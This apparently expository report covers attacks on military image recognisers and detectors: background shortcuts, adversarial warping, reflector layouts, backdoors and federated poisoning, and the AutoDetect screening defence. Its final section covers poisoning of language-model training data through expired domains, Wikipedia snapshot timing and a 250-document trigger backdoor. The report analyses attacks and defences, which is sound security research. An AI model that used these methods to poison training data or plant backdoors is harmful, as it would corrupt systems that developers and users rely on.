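Not every model behaves this way. In *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification*, Scharf, Trenti and colleagues (2026) trained a tensor network, a type of model borrowed from quantum physics. Researchers can calculate each pixel's importance directly from the trained network. It reached 99.05% accuracy on eight MSTAR classes, and the important pixels mostly covered the vehicle. However, the team had shrunk the images to 32 × 32 pixels, which probably removed much of the ground's fine texture.

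### Why test accuracy doesn't reveal a shortcut

The ground in MSTAR images is a shortcut because it predicts the right answer in the training data without being part of the vehicle. Developers normally test a model on images it didn't train on, which shows whether it has merely memorised individual pictures. But this test can't reveal a shortcut when the new images come from the same collection, because the ground is linked to the vehicle in those images too.

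Shaya's experiment with new scenes shows how misleading such a test can be. The network that saw only the ground scored 75.6% on fresh images from the scenes in which it had trained, but 6.9% on images from new scenes. The network that saw whole images fell from 96.8% to 22.8%. Blanking out the outer ground raised this to 30.8%, so the background had been reducing the network's accuracy in new scenes.

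The background explains only part of the fall in accuracy, though. Even with the outer ground blanked out, accuracy fell from 94.7% in familiar scenes to 30.8% in new ones. The experiment also couldn't fully separate vehicles from the ground, because Shaya kept a square of 80 × 80 pixels around each vehicle. A typical vehicle's box measured 45 × 45 pixels, so about two thirds of the square was still ground.

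Pretraining on radar images did not remove the shortcut. Shaya tested SARATR-X, a large model pretrained on about 180,000 SAR images. It matched the other network's 99.1% on MSTAR, so a buyer comparing those two scores would see no difference. With the vehicle blanked out, however, SARATR-X scored 79.2%, compared with 73.3% for the other network. Shaya suggests that the pretraining, in which the model fills in hidden parts of radar images, may have made it better at modelling terrain, but he did not test this.

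Networks can also use the viewing angle as a shortcut, which is relevant to the Air Force recogniser that failed when its view of missiles changed. In one of Shaya's experiments, 30 vehicle types had training images at both 15° and 60°, while ten had them only at 15°. At 60°, the network recognised those ten 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images at 60°. It mislabelled 89.5% of their 60° images as one of the other 30 types, whereas random guessing would do so 75% of the time. It had apparently learned to associate the steeper view with those 30 types.

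An army could meet the same problem with a new enemy vehicle that it has photographed from only one side. Shaya describes these errors as confident misidentifications, although the experiment counted labels and did not measure confidence scores. His proposed safeguard uses the radar's viewing angle instead of those scores. The operators know this angle, so the system can compare it with the closest angle in the reference images of each vehicle type and send the case to an analyst when the gap is large.

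### Bending the picture

Two recent studies present attacks on models that nobody has tampered with. In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that the models' reliance on clutter produces "negative robustness", meaning that a model can seem hard to fool because it makes little use of the vehicle, so altering the vehicle has little effect. An attacker who knows this can alter the background instead.

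Space-Reweighted Adversarial Warping (SRAW) warps a finished radar image to fool the recognition model. It divides the image into a 3 × 3 grid with one control point in each cell, and moving a point smoothly stretches the picture around it. The central point, over the vehicle, may move only slightly, while the eight outer points can move farther. A program uses the model's gradients, which measure how each movement affects the loss, to find a distortion that produces a wrong answer.

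SRAW fooled eight networks trained on MSTAR on an average of 78.6% of the images they had previously classified correctly, compared with 74.1% for the best of eight rival attacks. Any wrong class counted as a success. Zhang and colleagues then tried three standard defences on one network, where SRAW's success rate was 81.7% without a defence. Training on attacked images lowered the rate to 63.0%, but adding random noise lowered it only to 79.7%, and compressing the image only to 78.6%.

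The evidence for the attack is stronger than the evidence for negative robustness. Zhang and colleagues support the diagnosis with heat maps in which the model's attention falls more on the ground than on the vehicle. But SRAW also moves the vehicle a little, so its success rate doesn't isolate the effect of the background. Ordinary attacks already succeeded about 70% of the time, so these models weren't very robust anyway. The models' high accuracy is also doubtful evidence that they recognise vehicles, because the researchers divided MSTAR at random into training and test images. Shaya avoids random splits because they put neighbouring, nearly identical views of the same vehicle in both sets.

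SRAW assumes that the attacker has the complete model and can edit the image after the radar has produced it, which is rarely possible in the field. Zhang and colleagues say a physical version of the attack would be challenging, and suggest that deceptive jamming, which sends false echoes back to the radar, might eventually provide one.

### Reflectors around a tank

SAIPAS, by Lemeire and colleagues, uses corner reflectors, which an army could put in the field. A corner reflector consists of three metal plates at right angles, which bounce radar waves back towards their source and create a bright spot in the image. In the simulations the plates are 30 cm across. Earlier studies had found reflector positions that fool a model, but unlike SAIPAS, they assumed that the attacker knew the direction from which the radar would image the scene.

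Each reflector works over about a quarter of a circle, so four of them, facing 90° apart, cover every direction. A search program chooses their positions and orientations, collectively called $\Theta$, to maximise the model's average loss over many views of the same vehicle:

$$\max_{\Theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_n + r_n(\Theta)),\, y\big)$$

Here $x_n$ is the MSTAR image from the $n$th viewing angle, $r_n(\Theta)$ is the simulated echo of the reflectors from that angle, $f$ is the model, $\mathcal{L}$ is its loss and $y$ is the true class. The program averages over all the angles, so it favours a layout that works from most of them over one that works perfectly from a single angle.

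With four reflectors, AConvNet, a network designed for SAR images, misclassified 69.1% of the views it had previously got right. When the reflectors were placed at random, still facing all four ways, it misclassified only 7.4%. Bright spots alone therefore cause few errors, and the attack depends on placing them where this model is weak. The attack caused errors on 40.7% of views with three reflectors and 82.2% with eight. An attacker who knew the exact viewing angle could reach 99.2% with just one.

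Lemeire and colleagues still assumed that the attacker knows a lot, including the radar's technical specifications and, in the main test, the whole recognition model. To relax the second assumption, they designed layouts on one network and tested them on others. Layouts designed on AConvNet transferred well, fooling AlexNet 76.9% of the time. Layouts designed on other networks usually lost some of their effect when tested on a different one.

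The study tested the reflectors only in simulation. A program calculated their echoes and added them to existing MSTAR images. The calculation ignores waves that bounce between the reflectors and the hull, as well as cases where the vehicle blocks the radar's view of a reflector. Some of the chosen positions might obstruct a vehicle's moving parts or sensors. The layout also loses its precision if the vehicle moves relative to its surroundings. MSTAR shows each vehicle class on only one patch of ground, so the program designed and tested each layout on the same patch. The 69.1% is best read as a result for a parked vehicle in a known place.

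### Planting a shortcut

An attacker with access to the training data can create a weakness instead of searching for one. Scharf and colleagues did this in MSTAR by multiplying the ground in every image by a noise pattern, with a different pattern for each vehicle class. They left the vehicles unaltered, and the change is barely visible. The model trained on this data correctly classified 99.86% of test images altered in the same way, but only 82.18% of the original ones. In a second version, they changed a single background pixel in each image so that its brightness encoded the class. Accuracy was 99.3% with the altered pixel and 92.68% without it.

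The planted pattern raised the test score above the untampered model's 99.05%. A buyer who tested with data from the same corrupted source would have been more satisfied with the tampered model. Scharf and colleagues could spot both changes by calculating which pixels mattered to the finished model, but that calculation relies on the structure of tensor networks. With an ordinary network, the buyer would need clean test images from an independent source.

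A backdoor is harder to catch that way, because the model still performs well on clean images. In *CMo-IABA*, Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026) built backdoors for six types of network that classify SAR images, using MSTAR and a collection of ship images. Their trigger consists of noisy pixels, and a search program looks for versions that succeed often and are hard to see, while preserving the model's normal performance. They report that it beat five existing backdoor attacks on both success rate and visibility.

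In *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model without handing over their images. Each participant trains the model on its own data and sends only the parameter changes to a central server, which combines them. This might suit allies who don't want to share raw radar data, but it also prevents the server from inspecting the training images.

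In the experiments, ten participants trained a model on MSTAR. The malicious participants added a small bright reflection to some of their images, blended it in so that speckle would help hide it, and relabelled those images as a class of their choice. The table shows the attack success rate for four ways of combining the participants' changes to the model.

| Method | 1 malicious participant | 2 malicious participants | 3 malicious participants |
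|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 85.2% | 95.6% | 98.6% |
| Krum | 40.5% | 52.3% | 69.4% |
| Lockdown | 9.4% | 16.1% | 24.8% |
| NADAFD | 2.8% | 5.6% | 10.2% |

With plain averaging, one participant in ten made the backdoor work in 85% of attempts, and the model still classified 92.8% of clean images correctly. With three participants, the backdoor almost always worked, but clean accuracy dropped to 83.5%, which might have aroused suspicion.

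Krum rejects parameter changes that differ greatly from the rest. Hou and colleagues argue that it does poorly here because speckle makes honest participants' changes vary a lot too. Their method, NADAFD, searches for patterns in which participants disagree unusually strongly. It also trains the model on images with added speckle and gives less weight to participants whose changes vary widely from one round to the next. The method assumes that the server is honest. The researchers inserted their triggers digitally and did not test a physical reflector.

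An attacker who looks for a shortcut in an existing model doesn't need access to its training, but does need the model or a good substitute, and can only exploit the weaknesses it already has. SAIPAS, for instance, causes a wrong answer but doesn't control which one. Planting a backdoor lets the attacker choose both the trigger and the answer. The planted triggers in these studies also worked more often than the reflectors, although the models and conditions differed too much for a direct comparison.

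A defender can test whether a model relies on the ground around a vehicle by blanking out the vehicle. Planted triggers are harder to identify because they could be anything, and because clean models also have weak spots that act like triggers.

### Reducing reliance on the ground

The obvious remedy is to train the model on images of each vehicle on many kinds of ground. Geng and colleagues, whose work Shaya summarises, added training images with other clutter swapped in. Collecting images in more places isn't enough on its own. ATRNet-STAR covers five scenes, yet the vehicle could still be identified from the background 63.3% of the time, perhaps because each vehicle stood on its own spot within a scene. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) instead adds a term to the training process that is meant to counter the bias towards the background.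 Shaya leaves open which of the available methods works best when the scene changes.

Li and colleagues tried to remove one specific clue, the brightness of the ground relative to the vehicle. They defined the signal-to-clutter ratio as

$$\mathrm{SCR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\bar m_{\text{target}}}{\bar m_{\text{clutter}}}$$

where $\bar m$ is the average pixel value of each region. They rescaled the ground so that every image had a random ratio between 11 and 14 decibels, which makes the vehicle about 3.5 to 5 times as bright as the ground whatever its class. The clutter's share of the decision fell, but the larger networks continued to rely on it. Rescaling changes the brightness of the grass without changing its texture, and those networks had learned the texture too.

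Cutting the ground out of the image altogether removes more of the clue, with a modest loss of accuracy in familiar scenes. In Shaya's tests, that loss was 0.6 points on MSTAR and 3.5 points on ATRNet-STAR. In new scenes, accuracy rose by 8 points for the ordinary network and 9 for SARATR-X, but the better of the two was still wrong about seven times in ten. Shaya also knew where each vehicle was, whereas a system in the field has to find the vehicle before it can cut out the ground, and may make mistakes.

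This defence would probably remove much of SRAW's distortion, which falls mainly on the outer parts of the image. It would do little against SAIPAS. In the layout that Lemeire and colleagues published for a self-propelled gun, all four reflectors are within four metres of the vehicle's centre, so they would remain in the image.

Other defences draw on the physics of radar. A vehicle's echo comes largely from a limited number of strong reflecting points, whose behaviour engineers can model. *Scattering-guided class-irrelevant filtering for adversarially robust SAR automatic target recognition* uses this knowledge to remove parts of an image that don't help identify the class. A good score on MSTAR wouldn't show that such a filter works elsewhere, because MSTAR pairs each class with the same ground in training and testing.

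## Poisoning a military vehicle detector: the TNO experiment

The radar studies planted triggers in models that only have to identify a vehicle in a small cropped image. A detector must also find the vehicle in a larger scene, which makes a backdoor harder to plant. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch institute for applied research, tried to plant one using ordinary photographs of military vehicles. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack worked poorly, but that a method of finding poisoned images before training worked much better.

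### The dataset and the attack

Few labelled photographs of military vehicles are public, so the team built its own collection, MilCivVeh, from online sources. It has 1,456 images and 2,438 labelled objects in three classes: civilian car, military truck and military tank. It is much smaller than COCO, whose 2017 version has about 118,000 training images. The vehicles fill much of the frame, and most pictures show them from ground level rather than from a drone.

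The attack comes from *BadDet*, in which Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) introduced backdoors for detectors. They tested four versions on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, using two sets of everyday photographs, COCO and PASCAL VOC.

| Version | Effect of the trigger | Images poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object generation | An object appears where there is none | 10% | 95–98% |
| Regional misclassification | The object carrying the trigger changes class | 30% | 59–88% |
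| Global misclassification | Every object in the picture changes class | 30% | 47–76% |
| Object disappearance | The object carrying the trigger vanishes | 20% | 55–80% |

Liezenga and colleagues chose global misclassification. They argue that an enemy can't add invisible noise to the images inside a well-protected military system, but could attach a printed patch to a tank or a building. In a share of the training images, they blended a small, colourful square into the top left corner at 80% strength. They then changed the label of every object in those images to "military truck" and left the boxes in place.

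They fine-tuned two pretrained detectors, YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10, on the poisoned data and tested them on two copies of the test images. One copy was clean, and the other had the patch in every image. An attack counted as a success if the detector answered "military truck" on a patched image. For the clean images they used the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of reported objects that are right) and recall $R$ (the share of real objects that the detector finds):

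$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A detector with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 scores 0.72, or 72 on the scale from 0 to 100 used below.

### Results

The team tried nine patch sizes, from 10 to 50 pixels across. The table gives the best result and the average over all nine sizes for each share of poisoned images.

| Detector | Images poisoned | Best success rate (patch size) | Average success rate | Clean F1 at the best size |
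|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | – | – | 94.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 28.9% (15 pixels) | 21.9% | 80.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 52.2% (50 pixels) | 42.6% | 71.5 |
| YOLOv10 | None | – | – | 94.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 10.0% (30 pixels) | 7.6% | 87.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 39.4% (10 pixels) | 23.1% | 79.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 49.5% (35 pixels) | 42.7% | 69.1 |

The best results make the attack look more effective than it generally was. The 39.4% for YOLOv10 is an outlier, since no other patch size got above 24.0% with the same share of poisoned images. Liezenga and colleagues found no clear relation between patch size and success, so an attacker would have to find a good size by trial and error, presumably without access to the victim's training runs.

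The same version of the attack did better on civilian photographs. Chan and colleagues poisoned 30% of the images with a patch 49 pixels across and reached 75.7% on VOC and 48.5% on COCO with YOLOv3. TNO's closest match, a 50-pixel patch with 30% poisoned, reached 20.2%. But TNO also used a different pattern, only three classes and far less data (30% of MilCivVeh is at most 437 images, against tens of thousands in COCO). Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects, so the results don't show that tanks are harder to attack than everyday objects.

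### The patch or the wrong labels?

There is a more serious problem with these success rates. The poisoned detectors also called many objects "military truck" in images that had no patch. According to Liezenga and colleagues, this happened about as often as on patched images, and sometimes more often. The patch's own contribution is the difference between the two rates. For a detector $f$, an image $x$ of something other than a truck, its patched copy $T(x)$ and the target class $y_t$, it is

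$$\Pr\left[f(T(x)) = y_t\right] - \Pr\left[f(x) = y_t\right]$$

If the two rates are equal, the patch had no effect. In that case, the detector learned over thousands of training steps to often label tanks and cars as trucks, whether or not the patch was present.

That could happen if a detector ignored the patch completely. With 40% of the images poisoned, 60% of the tanks in its training data would be labelled "tank" and 40% "truck", and its loss would be lowest when it gave tanks scores of 0.6 and 0.4 for those classes. It could then classify any tank that looked slightly more like a truck than usual as a truck. With 20% poisoned, the scores would be 0.8 and 0.2, and it would misclassify few tanks. This is a conjecture, but it fits the averages in the table, which rise steeply with the share of wrong labels and are almost the same for both detectors.

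Liezenga and colleagues conclude that military detectors are vulnerable to BadDet, but also that the mislabelled data, rather than the patch, seems to cause the errors. These conclusions are in tension, and the evidence supports the second much better. Mislabelling two fifths of an army's training data would certainly damage its detector, but that is sabotage rather than a backdoor, because the attacker can't turn the errors on and off.

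Other researchers have designed tests that avoid this confusion. In *Attacking by Aligning*, Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023) put the trigger only on objects that the same poisoned detector had found and classified correctly without it, so any later failure was due to the trigger. They also ran untampered detectors on the triggered images to check that the patch wasn't simply covering the objects, and at most 6.6% of objects disappeared.

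### Would anyone notice?

None of the settings that TNO tried made the attack both effective and hard to notice. An acceptance test with correctly labelled images would probably catch the stronger attacks. A fall in F1 from 94.2 to 71.5 is hard to overlook for anyone who knows what the detector should score, and a developer who trains on MilCivVeh can get that reference score from a clean subset. With 20% of the images poisoned, YOLOv10 still scored between 87.9 and 92.2, which might pass, but the attack succeeded no more than 10% of the time.

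Inspecting the images would reveal the attack even sooner. Liezenga and colleagues reasonably assume that nobody inspects a large dataset in full, but a small sample would be enough here. If 20% of the images carry a patch, someone who opens 20 of them at random has a 99% chance of seeing at least one patch. On a platform like Ukraine's Avengers Labs, which has 5 million annotated frames, the attacker would also have to edit a million of them.

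An army could not carry out this attack just by sticking patches on its own vehicles. The enemy's drones would film the patches, but the enemy's annotators would still label a tank as a tank. BadDet requires someone who can also change the labels, such as an insider or a contractor.

The position of the patch is another obstacle. TNO's patch was in the top left corner in this experiment, but a crew can't choose where their tank appears in a hostile camera's frame. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of attack to train a detector called DETR with a patch in one fixed place. The attack succeeded 85% of the time with the patch in that place, but only about 4% of the time on average across the whole image. An attacker can fix this by varying the patch's position during training. When Chan and colleagues put the patch at random positions in both training and test images,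 their success rate on Faster R-CNN fell only slightly, from 61.5% to 58.9%.

An attacker could instead poison a large public dataset and wait for a developer to fine-tune a model that someone else had trained on it. TNO picked the version of BadDet least suited to this. Chan and colleagues poisoned COCO, trained detectors on it and then fine-tuned them on clean VOC images. The success rate fell to about 14% for global misclassification and about 18% for regional misclassification. Object disappearance, which an army could use to hide vehicles, still worked 51–63% of the time, and object generation, which it could use to create false ones, worked more than 90% of the time.

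### Attacks with less poison and correct labels

Cheng and colleagues showed how to make a detector miss objects without changing any labels. They scattered small patches over the training images, outside all the bounding boxes. A detector learns to give low scores to regions that contain no object, so it came to associate the patch with background. When they later placed the patch on an object, the score dropped and the detector no longer drew a box around it. To make the detector report objects that weren't there, they put the patch on real examples of the target class during training, so that the patch alone would later trigger a detection.

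With 5% of COCO's images poisoned, the disappearance attack worked on YOLOv3 92.6% of the time, and mean average precision on clean images was only slightly lower than an untampered model's (43.9, against 44.3). With 1% poisoned, the attack worked 43.9% of the time. The generation attack needed even less poisoned data because its target class, hair dryers, is rare, as military target classes often are. Altering every image of a hair dryer changed 0.16% of the dataset and gave a success rate of 99.1%.

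In principle, this suits an army much better than BadDet does. Its soldiers could leave patterned panels in open fields where enemy drones film. The enemy would correctly label those fields as empty, and the army could later put the panels on its tanks. Nobody has reported such an attempt. Getting enough panels into the enemy's training set would be difficult, as 5% of the images is still a lot.

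The method was less successful in later tests by Dunnett and colleagues, who repeated the disappearance attack on FCOS, Faster R-CNN and DINO and got success rates of only 32–38%. Cheng's team had used a patch of fixed size in training and testing, whereas Dunnett's team scaled it with the object, since a real patch looks smaller from farther away. Scattering patches of random sizes during training raised the success rates to 55–80%. On DINO, where the attack worked best, this also lowered the detector's score on clean images from 50.4 to 38.5.

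Attacks become even less effective when the trigger is a physical object. With BadDet+, Dunnett and colleagues hid 93–98% of traffic signs from detection when they edited the trigger into the pictures, but only 60–85% in photographs of signs with a physical trigger. TNO inserted all its patches digitally, so even its modest results may overstate how well the attack would work in the field.

*TransCAB* (2022) needs far less poisoned data because it exploits a routine step that nobody monitors. Training software shrinks large photographs to a fixed size before passing them to the detector. An attacker who knows that size and the shrinking method can alter a large image so that it looks ordinary at full size but becomes a different picture when shrunk. In this attack, the shrunken picture contains an extra person wearing a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear. Because that person isn't in the full-size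 image, there is no box around them, and the detector learns to treat people in that T-shirt as background.

With 0.14% of the images poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across four detectors, in video of people wearing the real shirt. Someone who checks the full-size images will find every label correct, but inspecting the images after shrinking them to the detector's input size would expose the attack. The attacker must be able to supply image files, which a dishonest data supplier can do but a tank crew can't.

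Image classifiers remain much easier targets. The clean-label attack *Checkerboard* succeeded 95.7% of the time with 20 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures. Liezenga and colleagues warn that similar attacks would be much more dangerous than BadDet if someone adapted them to detectors. However, *Mirage* (2026), a study of backdoors in detectors that use laser scans, notes that clean-label attacks on detectors are harder to carry out than attacks with wrong labels.

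Newer attacks don't always poison less of the training data. Liu and colleagues used an ordinary mug as their trigger, photographed from many angles and pasted into images at many sizes and positions so that it works wherever a camera sees it. They poisoned 30% of the images to change objects' classes and 70% to make objects disappear. Such high rates are possible because the attacker in their scenario trains the model and publishes it for download, so nobody else sees the data.

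### AutoDetect

Liezenga and colleagues wanted a defence that needs only the dataset, so that a developer could screen images before training any detector on them. Their three-step method, AutoDetect, relies on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on normal photographs rebuilds familiar textures well and unfamiliar ones badly.

1. Rebuild each image and measure the error at every pixel.
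2. Average the error over small squares, which the team calls slices. With slices 25 pixels across, moved one pixel at a time over an image of 320 × 320, that makes about 88,000 overlapping slices.
3. Take the slice with the largest average error and compare it with the slice errors of images known to be clean. If it is unusually large, flag the image.

In symbols, if $e_p$ is the error at pixel $p$ and $S$ is a slice of $|S|$ pixels, the image's score is

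$$q = \max_{S}\ \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p \in S} e_p$$

The team fitted a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ to the clean slice errors. AutoDetect flags the image if $\Phi\big((q-\mu)/\sigma\big) > t$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $t$ is a threshold that the user sets. The team suggests 0.95 or higher.

Suppose clean slices have an average error of 0.010 with a standard deviation of 0.004. A threshold of 0.95 then corresponds to an error of about 0.0166, so a patch that fills a slice and has an error of 0.030 gets its image flagged. The test compares the worst of 88,000 slices with the whole range of slices, so the threshold does not give the false alarm rate. Users must measure that separately by counting how many clean images exceed the threshold.

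The team trained the autoencoder on COCO alone, and training it on military images didn't help. For MilCivVeh, the team needed only 99 clean military images to establish what normal errors look like, few enough for a person to check by hand.

To test the method, the researchers put a 25-pixel patch at a random position in a copy of every test image and mixed the copies with the originals. The table shows the AUROC for AutoDetect and three alternatives.

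| Method | MilCivVeh | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.941 | 0.970 | 0.965 |
| PAD | 0.902 | 0.725 | 0.633 |
| PaDiM | 0.538 | 0.555 | 0.637 |
| TRACE (figures from its own study) | – | 0.939 | 0.924 |

An AUROC of 0.941 means that a patched image gets a higher score than a clean one 94% of the time. PAD looks for regions that don't fit their surroundings and came close to AutoDetect on MilCivVeh, but it was so slow that the team ran it on only a tenth of the COCO images. PaDiM comes from factory inspection, where it looks for defects in products that otherwise look alike, unlike photographs of vehicles in varied scenes. Three other inspection methods did no better than chance on COCO.

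The comparison with TRACE is uneven because Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, designed it to check images as they reach a finished detector, not to clean a training set. TRACE blends different backgrounds faintly into an image and records how much each detection's confidence score changes. A real object's score changes with the background, while the score of an object created by a trigger stays nearly the same. To find triggers that hide objects, TRACE pastes stop signs across the image and looks for places where the detector fails to detect them.

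The TRACE figures in the table are for YOLOv5, another member of the YOLO family. With DETR, TRACE scored 0.846 on COCO and 0.774 on VOC against the same attack. AutoDetect never uses a detector, so its scores don't depend on the choice of detector and don't show whether any of the images it caught would have planted a working backdoor.

### What the screening would miss

AutoDetect performs poorly on patches smaller than its slices. A patch 10 pixels across covers only 16% of a 25-pixel slice. In the example above, the slice's average error would be 0.16 × 0.030 + 0.84 × 0.010 = 0.0132, which is below the cut-off of 0.0166. On COCO, the measured AUROC fell from 0.965 for 25-pixel patches to 0.802 for 20, 0.527 for 15 and 0.503 for 10, which is no better than chance. Shrinking the slices to 10 pixels raised the AUROC for 10-pixel patches only to 0.632.

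Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches can poison a detector. Their own best result with 30% of the data poisoned came from a 10-pixel patch, although the wrong labels may explain that. Chan and colleagues provide better evidence that small patches work. They made false objects appear more than 95% of the time with a trigger 9 pixels across, so a user of AutoDetect can't safely ignore small patches.

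AutoDetect's success also depended on the patch's pattern. It was best at finding a checkerboard, whose sharp contrast is rare in nature, and worst at finding a picture of a banana with a white border. Ordinary objects used as triggers, such as the T-shirt in *TransCAB* and the mug in *DETOUR*, are harder still to find. They look like things in normal photographs, so an autoencoder is not especially likely to rebuild them badly. A military equivalent might be a fuel drum or a certain way of draping a net. The TNO researchers didn't test such triggers, and they don't expect AutoDetect to work on attacks without a patch.

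TransCAB's images could defeat the screening in another way. Their hidden picture appears only at the size the attacker prepared for. If AutoDetect shrinks images to 320 pixels and the detector uses 416, the two may receive different pictures.

AutoDetect also ignores the labels, although wrong labels are the most obvious sign of poisoning in BadDet. A developer could train a detector on a small trusted set and check every image where its output differs strongly from the label. That would catch tanks labelled as trucks whatever the patch looked like, but it would not catch clean-label attacks. More generally, according to the survey by Abbasi and colleagues, screening a dataset works against many visible patches and wrong labels, but not against backdoors planted directly in the model.

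Checking the detector's behaviour covers some of this gap. Zhang and colleagues tested TRACE on a backdoor triggered by two ordinary things appearing together, such as a person and an umbrella. Such an image contains no foreign pattern to find, yet TRACE reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85. An attacker who controls the training and knows how TRACE works can lower its AUROC to about 0.6, but this also weakens the backdoor. In one case, the backdoor's success rate fell from 97.5% to 73.3%. Developers can also search the finished model for planted triggers, which is the aim of the US TrojAI programme.

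Even where AutoDetect works, most of its alarms may be false. Half of the images in TNO's test carried a patch, a far higher share than a real dataset would have. At a threshold of 0.95, the method classified 95% of the VOC images correctly. If it missed 5% of poisoned images and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones, then in a set of 100,000 images with 1,000 poisoned, it would flag 950 poisoned images and 4,950 clean ones. People would still have to check 5,900 images, but not all 100,000.

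Deleting every flagged image would be risky for an army, because AutoDetect flags whatever looks unusual, and that could include the rare vehicles and odd camouflage that a military detector most needs to learn. Liezenga and colleagues designed it to report suspicious images rather than delete them, partly because a defender can learn something about the enemy's methods from a patch in the data. They leave for later work the question that matters most to a user, whether removing the flagged images and retraining the detector eliminates the backdoor.

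## Training data from the open web and military language models

The attack on TNO's vehicle detectors required someone who could relabel 20 to 40% of the images. An outsider can tamper much more easily with the training data of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. The right answer is whatever token comes next in the document, so anyone whose web page ends up in the training set has written both the example and its label.

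In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) argues that poisoning differs from ordinary hacking because the attacker may only need to leave corrupted material where developers are likely to collect it, without ever entering a protected system.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could do this in practice.

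One attack works because many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses and captions, for reasons of copyright, privacy and storage. Each developer then downloads the images from those addresses. If the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, the name lapses and anyone can buy it. The new owner can't change the captions in the list but can put any picture at the old addresses.

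At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought a year's control of 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used datasets. That is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, and on the day of its release, domains hosting 0.1% of its images were already for sale for less than $1,000 in total.

The researchers bought six domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but their server returned only error messages. They then simulated an attack by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and training a model on it to match pictures with captions. The model gave one chosen picture the attacker's label in 60% of attempts. This kind of attack affects a single picture, so it would not hide every tank with a certain marking.

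The other way to poison web training data is through Wikipedia. Developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia produces twice a month. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot permanently keeps whatever was on the page when the copying program reached it. The program works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when it would reach an article to within about half an hour. An attacker has to edit early enough to make the snapshot but late enough that editors don't undo the change first. The researchers estimated that, with the best timing, malicious edits could get into 6.5% of English articles. Across 36 language editions, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

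These percentages come from past editing records. The researchers did not change any articles, and they acknowledge that Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing would probably stop anyone from poisoning that many.

### What has changed since 2023

Six of the ten datasets, including LAION-400M, now publish a cryptographic hash for each image. A hash is a short code that changes if the file changes at all. The most popular download tool can check these hashes and discard any image that doesn't match. However, three large datasets released after the study's first version have no hashes.

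Checking hashes also discards a lot of harmless material, because websites routinely resize and recompress their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in an older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. A developer who required an exact match would lose two thirds of the dataset.

Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia copy its articles into each snapshot in random order, or hold each snapshot for a day to include editors' corrections. They notified Wikipedia but do not report that it adopted either measure.

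They also looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison two of the datasets, and found none. The one domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed that the difficulty of poisoning a model should be measured by the number of poisoned samples, not by their percentage of the training data. Researchers had previously used the percentage, which made large models seem hard to poison because even 0.1% of their data is more text than most attackers could plant. The study's team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

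Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. They gave larger models proportionally more clean text, normally 20 tokens per parameter, so the same 250 documents made up a smaller share of the larger models' data.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
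| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The trigger was "sudo", a computer command, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication. The aim was to make a model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

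To measure this, the researchers used perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability that a language model gives to token $i$ given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. The team had the models continue 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 in perplexity already meant visibly damaged writing. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor.

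The extra clean text probably failed to dilute the poison in part because the trigger, like the orange square in the tank pictures, almost never appeared in the clean data. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution. In further tests on an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, they varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. This pattern may not always hold, and another kind of backdoor might need more than 250 documents.

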